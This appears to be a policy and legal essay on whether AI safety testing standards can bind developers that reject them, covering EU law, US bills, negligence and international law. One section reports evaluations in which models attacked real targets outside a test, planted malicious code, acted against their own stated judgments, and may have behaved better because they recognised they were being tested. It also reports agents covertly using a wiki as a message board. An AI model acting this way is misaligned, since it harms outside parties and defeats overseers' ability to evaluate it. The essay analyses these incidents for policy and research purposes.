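| Same lead, with a penalty of 1 for refusing | 1 | 8 | Each gets 1.5 and has no reason to leave |

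The first case has two stable outcomes: either everyone is certified or nobody is. In both, nobody wants to switch alone. Three founders would each lose 2 at the start. Seven would have to join together to break even, and beyond that number the scheme needs no enforcement.

The second case has no such point. Even when all nine rivals are certified, the tenth does better by refusing, and the same is true of each of the others. If the lead depends on rivals holding back, they are all worse off once everyone has refused, because nobody has a lead and each gets 0 instead of the 1.5 it got before.

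A penalty of 1 makes full certification stable again, but it would not get the scheme started. That would take a penalty of 5, at which even the first developer to join would do no worse than by refusing. How buyers or governments might impose a real penalty is a separate question.

With these figures, the convention survives without a penalty only if refusing is worth no more than 1.5. That threshold is specific to this example, and real developers differ in size and in how much they stand to gain. If the largest developer's certificate did most to reassure buyers, its refusal alone might end the scheme. But for any figures of this kind, a convention sustains itself only where refusing brings no large advantage.

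Some parts of AI certification meet this condition better than others. A developer gains little by using its own format for reporting incidents, so a common format might spread without much pressure. But a developer that delays a finished model for a month of tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Several developers have already made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do, as one would expect given that risk.

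### Thermometers and validity

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a test has *validity*, meaning that it measures what people think it measures. This would be true even if every developer joined. The delegates in Washington didn't have this problem when they chose a meridian, because no choice could have been false.

Much of any testing scheme is open to choice. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré held that choosing the axioms of geometry was like choosing a measuring standard such as the metric system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that experiments guide the choice but leave it free. SAFA could likewise define a "frontier-class" model as one that scores above 70 on some index, though 65 or 75 would work as well.

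Even a definition may be overturned by evidence, though. Newtonian physicists defined kinetic energy as half of mass times velocity squared, and Einstein's mechanics later showed the equation to be false. A body that defines a dangerous model by its benchmark score should expect to revise the definition, for instance if some models score low but still cause damage.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people came to trust thermometers when they had nothing better to check them against. By the eighteenth century, makers could agree to mark 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, and to divide the distance between them equally. This agreement settled the scale, but not whether the liquid in the tube expanded by the same amount for each equal rise in temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at both ends gave different readings in between. Finding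 out which was right required knowing the true temperature, which required a thermometer that was already reliable.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. He calculated how warm the mixture ought to be and found that mercury thermometers gave the closest reading. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which he couldn't check without a thermometer.

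In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers continued to agree even when he changed the density of the air inside, so he preferred them.

Passing this test did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, because instruments that agree can share an error. Chang thinks confidence grew through what he calls *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists use a crude instrument to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first. A vote for mercury in 1800 would have made everyone's reports easier to compare, but it would not have changed how mercury expands.

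Unlike the water Regnault measured, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI looks for this. The institute places a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and watches for attempts to sabotage safety research. It also examines whether the model can distinguish such tests from real use.

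The method found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, but AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In tests of later models, AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. A post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argues that alignment assessments must improve before anyone relies on them. Its author considers the weaknesses tolerable for now because Mythos-level models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case, but is unsure whether current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model in about a year.

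### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an AISI test. Anthropic and AISI both published investigations on 23 October. A few researchers at each organisation had access to the complete transcripts, and each organisation then ran its own experiments.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators test. The researchers went back to the moment before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model would continue from. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the target.

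After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A certifier that relied on asking Mythos 5 about its intentions would therefore have learned very little about how it behaved.

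Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even when their own answers indicated that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions varied with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap. Regnault had a similar problem with mercury thermometers, whose readings changed with the type of glass.

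Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each one attempted a supply-chain attack against somebody outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Mythos 5 tried to deliver the code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%.

Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored zero, apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might attack if those obstacles were smaller. If the pass mark were zero, both models would get the same certificate even though they may pose quite different risks.

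A model's suspicions can distort the results in either direction. If it thinks the whole setting is fake, it may attack where it would not attack real people, and the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that suspects someone is checking its alignment may instead behave better than usual, which would make the test understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it far more often and attacked far less.

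For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently credit the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic published its own findings in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Brinsa's *Safe, as They See It* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and the newer models between 0% and 13%. It adds that Anthropic doubts that awareness of the test explains the difference. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the company's view more cautiously, reporting that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed.

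Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that its successors behaved much better. In Regnault's terms, their instruments match. But the results would also match if the newer models had recognised the tests in both sets of experiments.

Brinsa presents the case as one body of evidence with two honest readings. That is a little too simple, because the organisations shared the transcripts but not every experiment, and their confidence may differ partly because they tried different things. Anthropic also knows how it trained the models, information that AISI says it lacks. But Anthropic sells the models and would benefit if its training turned out to have worked.

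AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. If METR agreed with Anthropic, there would be two opinions against one, but the newer models might still have behaved well because they suspected a test. An experiment they could not recognise as a test would be more informative. If they still refused to attack, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, but it reports that awareness of simulation rose across three successive OpenAI models, so evaluators may have to keep improving the tests just to stop newer models from recognising them more often.

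In the meantime, as Brinsa points out, the developer's reading determines by default whether a model ships. A certification scheme could instead count an improvement towards a pass only after evaluators have shown that test awareness doesn't account for it. Developers could settle on such a rule by convention, since it concerns who should bear the risk of being wrong. A holdout that objected to the rule would be disagreeing about policy, and might reasonably have to give way to the others. But if a holdout's complaint is that the test doesn't detect dangerous models, the number of signatories doesn't answer it. The others would need to show that the test works, and the holdout would need to show why it thinks otherwise.

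## How voluntary standards gain legal force over companies that reject them

A voluntary standard can have legal consequences even for a company that rejects it. Legislators can accept compliance with the standard as evidence that a company has obeyed the law, so a company that rejects the standard has to supply other evidence. Judges can consult the standard when deciding whether a company was careful. A statute can also require every large developer to hire an outside assessor, whether or not the developer agrees.

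### Presumption of conformity

Since the 1980s, much EU product law has set requirements in general terms and left standards bodies to work out the details. The AI Act of 2024 does the same for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Act sets a requirement. For example, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for meeting it.
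3. The Commission checks the standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a *harmonised standard*.
4. If a system meets the standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless somebody shows otherwise.
5. A company that ignores the standard must show in some other way that its system meets the requirements.

Both companies have the same legal duty, but the second must persuade a regulator that its own robustness test is good enough, while the first can cite the standard.

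A provider of a biometric identification system may assess the system itself only if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must bring in an independent assessor.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute, because the Act's requirements concern whether a particular product endangers people's health, safety or rights. The European bodies have therefore been writing a separate standard for quality management.

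The Commission requested the European standards in 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The quality management standard was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, and the two bodies then aimed to finish the main set by the end of 2026.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave companies more time to comply. Without it, they would have had to comply from August 2026 with no agreed way to show that they did. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as toys. The first date gives companies 16 extra months, whether or not they intend to use the standards.

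### The code of practice and the companies that refused it

The main duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

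Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

Developers that sign the EU code of practice may use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

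Meta refused to sign the code. The Decoder reported that Meta complained of legal uncertainty and of requirements stricter than those in the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies.

If Meta is right that the code demands more than the Act does, it has a sound reason not to sign, because the European Commission can only enforce the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. The Commission expects companies that have not signed the code to report their safety measures and explain why those are sufficient. It suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's.

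The code therefore affects Meta even though Meta rejected it, because Meta has to argue about a list of measures that other people wrote. If Meta leaves out a measure, it may have to explain either what it does instead or why the Act doesn't require that measure. It can win that argument, and it could take a dispute over a fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission's position is that a company loses the benefit of the code for any chapter it leaves out. xAI can therefore use the code to demonstrate compliance on safety, but it needs its own evidence on transparency and copyright.

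The Commission also warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about what they do. The extra paperwork puts pressure on companies to sign, and a small developer with few lawyers would feel it more than Meta does. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but "forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused.

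### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand information, test a model or have someone else test it, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024, 3% would be nearly $5 billion.

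Such a fine would punish a breach of the Act, and refusing to sign the code isn't a breach. A developer can legally turn away a private evaluator such as METR, but refusing to let the Commission test a model can itself lead to a fine. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties if the model poses systemic risk, though developers have longer to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

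The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked some of the most advanced developers about safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

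The Commission had warned that roughly this would happen to companies it knew little about. But the recipients' names are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was among them. Failing to talk to the AI Office seems to have mattered at least as much as failing to sign.

The Commission took a sterner tone in September. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents used an Austrian university wiki as a message board, and it filed an incident report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. Cornelißen notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before a recall order. A company can offer commitments during that dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding, so a developer that refused to sign the code could still end up legally bound by its own commitments.

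Enforcement also takes staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. A month later, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies. Arab48 points out that a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The hardest cases for these powers, such as a developer that refuses access outright, may still be to come.

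### Whom an unpublished standard binds

The Court of Justice has considered a law that makes private standards compulsory without publishing their text. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. It cites those methods by number, and anyone who wants to read them has to buy them.

Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, objected to the test. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that dilute the smoke. The ISO machine leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine records. The foundation wanted the Dutch authorities to use a method that accounts for this and to take cigarettes that exceeded the limits off the market.

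In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), decided in 2022, the court gave each side part of what it wanted:

- The law did require the ISO methods, and it was valid. The tobacco industry's participation in writing ISO standards was not enough to invalidate it.
- A standard that EU law makes compulsory binds the general public only if the Official Journal has published it.
- Companies are bound even without that publication if they can get the official text through national standards bodies.
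- If the ISO methods could not be used against the foundation, the Dutch court had to decide without them whether the methods in use were consistent with the rest of the law.

A developer that rejects a compulsory standard gains little by objecting that the standard costs money to read, because it can buy a copy. Someone harmed by the product has a better argument, because the law should not hold them to a text they could not freely consult.

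The harmonised standards under the AI Act differ because companies may choose not to use them. The ruling leaves open whether a member of the public could resist a presumption of conformity on the same ground. That problem may shrink because the court held in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. The non-profit Public.Resource.Org had brought that case over toy safety standards.

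Secret tests like AISI's would be a harder case. If a law required developers to pass one, a developer might argue that it could not obtain the rules binding it. A legislature could reduce this risk by publishing the procedure and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

### When a private certifier must obey market law

Legal recognition can also create duties for the certifier. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings that join water and gas pipes and sold them in Germany with a certificate from DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry. DVGW then introduced a test that exposed a fitting's rubber seal to hot water for 3,000 hours. Fra.bo didn't submit a result, and DVGW cancelled its certificate.

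Fra.bo argued that this obstructed trade between EU countries. DVGW replied that the rules on free movement of goods apply to states, and that it was a private association. In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11), decided in 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that those rules applied to DVGW's standards and certificates too. It reached this conclusion because of DVGW's position in the German market:

1. German law treated fittings that DVGW had certified as meeting the legal requirements.
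2. DVGW was the only body that could issue such a certificate, and the alternative procedure was of little practical use.
3. Nearly all German customers bought only certified fittings, so a company without the certificate could hardly sell there.

The ruling meant that DVGW might have to justify the 3,000-hour test before a national court, much as a government would have to justify an import restriction. The ruling did not find the test unreasonable.

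Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are unlikely to be in this position, because several of them compete and European law doesn't treat their certificates as proof of compliance. A single AI certifier whose approval opened the European market would be much closer to DVGW. A careful developer that rejected a poor test could then go to court and ask the certifier to defend it. (Access to an AI model is often a service and not a good, but the court has also applied the rules on free movement of services to private bodies with enough control over a market.)

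Fra.bo's argument concerned trade, so it would not help every company that rejects a standard. A developer that refused a well-designed safety test would probably lose a similar case, because public safety can justify a restriction that goes no further than necessary.

### Negligence and the tugs without radios

After something has gone wrong, courts can also use a standard to judge a developer that rejected it. Someone who sues for negligence must generally show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused their injury. An industry standard can help establish the second point by giving the jury some idea of what a reasonable company does.

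Courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of the care the law requires, as happened in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A college football player broke his leg, and doctors at the hospital put it in a cast that was too tight. He eventually lost part of the leg. The hospital argued that it had to do only what similar hospitals nearby did. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury also consider national hospital accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of the care it owed, but the jury did not have to treat them as conclusive.

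If a developer declined an AI standard, a claimant's lawyer could still cite the standard in court. The lawyer would argue that other companies ran the required test before release, that it was affordable, and that the defendant skipped it. The developer could answer that it ran a better test. If it could show this, the claim would fail, so a careful developer that rejects a standard's weak quiz and pays biologists to run a stronger study has little to fear from this argument.

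A company can follow its industry's practice and still be held liable. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, which tug owners did not yet generally supply. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that receivers were cheap and useful, and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. Industry practice is evidence of proper care, but courts decide what proper care requires.

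Developers that sign a weak AI safety standard could be as negligent as a company that never signed. If every frontier developer used the same multiple-choice quiz, and a practical test that would have revealed the danger was available at a modest price, it would be a poor defence that nobody used the practical test.

Hand later put the comparison into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

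*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an outside test costs $3 million and would reduce the chance of a $2 billion loss by 0.25 percentage points (these numbers are invented). The test would prevent an expected $5 million in losses, more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent by this formula. If the test reduced the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an expected $2 million in losses, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

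Nobody can estimate the probability of harm from a frontier model with much confidence. That gives courts a reason to look at standards, which at least record what some experts thought worth doing. It also makes causation, the third part of a negligence claim, difficult to prove. The claimant has to show that the missing test would probably have prevented the injury, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so it might not have revealed the problem.

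Negligence law has two other weaknesses as a control on holdouts: it usually applies after the harm, and even a large company cannot fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. It still gives uncertified developers a reason to keep good records of their testing, because they may need to show them to a jury.

### State laws that mention standards

A law can give companies a reason to follow a standard without making it compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't require any particular standard, so a developer can reject ISO/IEC 42001, but it can face a penalty for not following the framework it has published.

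Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a legal defence to a company that found and corrected a violation, if it was also following ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. A company using its own methods would have had to show that they were at least as good to get the same protection.

A standard that gains legal force from a statute can lose it when the statute changes. The defence never came into use. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thinks the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

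Texas still has a similar defence for companies that discover a violation through their own review while substantially following a recognised risk framework. New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws closer to California's. Developers therefore face several related sets of rules, and a bill in Congress would determine which of them remain in force.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make outside assessment compulsory rather than only reward companies for it. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. It divides developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers before it.

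| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main new duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check |
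| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

Like the audit in the White House Accord, the yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier for the very large developers must go further and judge whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It treats the remaining catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

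The bill calls these verifiers "independent verification organizations". It would work in the following way:

1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, writes the licensing rules.
2. A would-be verifier submits its tests and methods, with evidence of its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary licenses it if the plan is adequate.
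3. Each very large developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and recommends corrections.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The verifier then gives its opinion of that response, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.
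6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.

A developer could choose its verifier but could not go without one. Without one, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, so a rich company could not simply pay the penalty and continue without a verifier.

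The bill has less direct power over a developer that accepts a verifier and then ignores the verifier's advice. The main penalties are for failing to retain a verifier, give it access or file the required responses. The bill does not clearly make it an offence to disagree with a recommendation, though later rules may specify when corrective action is compulsory. A developer that ignored a recommendation would mostly face bad publicity, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

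Supporters see the choice of verifiers as an advantage. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing lets methods change as AI does, while detailed standards in a statute would stay fixed. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete while remaining accountable for real-world outcomes.

Competition could also help a developer find a lenient verifier. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, raised this concern at a December discussion, referring to companies that choose and pay their own auditors. The bill offers some protection by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected,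 unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

Beyond licensing, however, verifiers would face little accountability. The bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. American courts have sometimes been stricter with private standard-setters. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had not recommended a test that might have kept a patient from receiving blood infected with HIV. Because a single disaster could bankrupt a verifier, immunity may be the only way to persuade anyone to verify a frontier model, though it also removes one reason for verifiers to be strict.

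### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

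Its treatment of state law has caused much of the trouble. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cited the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the bill would displace state laws immediately, although the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports his objection. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the duty to retain a verifier could not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. The delay might be longer, because the last 12 months start only when the first verifier able to take on clients is licensed.

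Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

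Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which should help a stricter bill pass, although President Trump could still veto it. At the December discussion, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's Alan Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time.

### Private bodies and public law

All of these routes give some public power to unelected people. Committees at CEN and CENELEC decide what "robust" means in practice, and a licensed verifier would decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can afford to send experts to standards meetings every month, while most of the people a product might hurt don't know the meetings happen. A company that rejects a standard can reasonably ask why it should obey rules its competitors helped write.

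In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that allowed the largest coal producers, together with a majority of the miners, to set working hours for the whole industry. The court objected partly because the law let some companies regulate their unwilling competitors. Cohere could make much the same argument if Congress gave the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the power to write binding rules.

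The usual reply is that private experts may advise and assess as long as public officials keep control. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them. The EU relies on similar reasoning. CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, but these have no special legal effect until the European Commission accepts them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set the goal, an official would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, and only the government could suspend a model or seek a penalty.

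This answer is good on formal power but less convincing where the law leaves the real decision to the private body. Deciding whether "benefits outweigh the risk" requires judgment. One verifier might accept a small chance of a catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research, and another might not. The Under Secretary would approve their methods in advance, but an official with too few specialists might have to take the verifiers' word for what those methods could show.

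Legislators can limit the problem by naming a dated edition of a standard in the statute and requiring officials to approve each new one. Colorado's original law instead referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, so a revision could have changed the conditions for the legal defence without a vote. If a private body wrote the standard, the same wording would let that body amend the law. Requiring approval would delay updates, which matters when models change every few months. But a company that rejected the standard would know exactly which text it would be judged against, and could argue against a revision before it took effect.

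## Whether a state can be held to a standard it did not accept

A legislature can impose a standard on a company that rejects it, because the company does business where the legislature's laws apply. No legislature has that power over states. International law relies mainly on treaties, which bind the governments that join them, so a government that doesn't want foreigners testing its developers' models can generally avoid it by not signing. Customary international law and trade law can still create duties for a state that never accepted a particular standard, but neither currently requires any state to have AI models tested.

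### Treaties, custom and objectors

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the basic rule that a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents. Under Article 35, the consent must be express and in writing. Locke claimed something similar for individuals, but international courts really do apply the rule to states. Even if every other country joined a treaty on AI testing, the United States could lawfully ignore it. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, though it regards many of its provisions as customary law.)

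Customary international law binds states even if they have signed nothing. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they think the law requires it. A rule that began in a treaty can become custom and then bind states that never joined the treaty.

The International Court of Justice considered when a treaty rule becomes custom in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from each country's coast, as a 1958 convention prescribed. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, and because its coast curves inward, the line would have left it a small share. Its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom and so bound Germany anyway. The court rejected this by 11 votes to 6. It looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, included the states the rule specially affected,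 and showed a belief in a legal duty.

AI testing falls well short of this. The specially affected states would surely include the United States and China, where companies train the most capable models, and the two have no common practice. Many developers that submit to outside tests do so voluntarily, so even widespread testing would be weak evidence that anyone considers it a legal duty. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN in September mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The increase shows concern, but a government that asks for a new rule is not claiming that the rule already exists.

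A government that wanted to rely on custom would do better to start from the old rule that states must not knowingly let people use their territory to harm other states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, the International Court of Justice added that a state must assess an industrial project's environmental impact if the project may do significant harm across a border. The court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law.

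In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia could argue by analogy that the United States should have required someone to assess the risk of such access beforehand. No international court has extended the duty to assess risk this far. If one did, the United States would be much like a developer that must test its models but may choose the test.

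A state can also exempt itself from a new custom by objecting early enough. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the lines states draw across bays to claim the water inside could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that the state must object while the rule is still forming, make its objection clear to other states, and keep objecting.

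The United States is building a record of objection, whether or not it intends to. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI, and in September 2026 he warned it that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before that warning, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. But these are objections to an international regulator, and Trump has since signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside audits. It would therefore be harder for the United States to show that it had persistently objected to testing.

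The Security Council could act much faster than custom develops, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and in 2001 it ordered all of them to make financing terrorism a crime. The Kratsios warning came at the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which called the meeting, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in areas such as biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

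### Guzman's case against consent

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, thinks international law gives too much weight to refusals. In *Against Consent* (2012) he argues that requiring consent largely confines states to changes that leave every one of them better off, because a state can refuse any change that would leave it worse off, however much the others would benefit. The law therefore favours the status quo, which seriously hinders efforts to solve problems such as climate change, where some countries would have to bear large costs.

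Suppose a testing treaty would be worth 10 to each of nine states and would cost a tenth state 15. The world would gain 75 overall, but the tenth state would refuse. The other nine could pay it 15 or a little more to join, which would cost them less than 2 each. But the tenth state has a reason to exaggerate its costs and hold out for most of the others' gain of 90, and each of the nine has a reason to let the rest pay.

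Guzman wants states to keep the requirement of consent but compromise on it when enough is at stake, for example by giving international organisations more power to act without every member's approval.

The usual defence of requiring consent is sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that states are equals and none has authority over another. If a majority of states could bind the rest, one vote per state would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same say as India, while weighting votes by wealth or power would let strong states legislate for weak ones. There is an ugly precedent in the nineteenth century, when Western governments imposed unequal treaties on China and Japan and justified them partly by a "standard of civilisation" that they had written themselves. Majority decisions would also be hard to enforce, because a state that lost a vote might ignore the result or leave.

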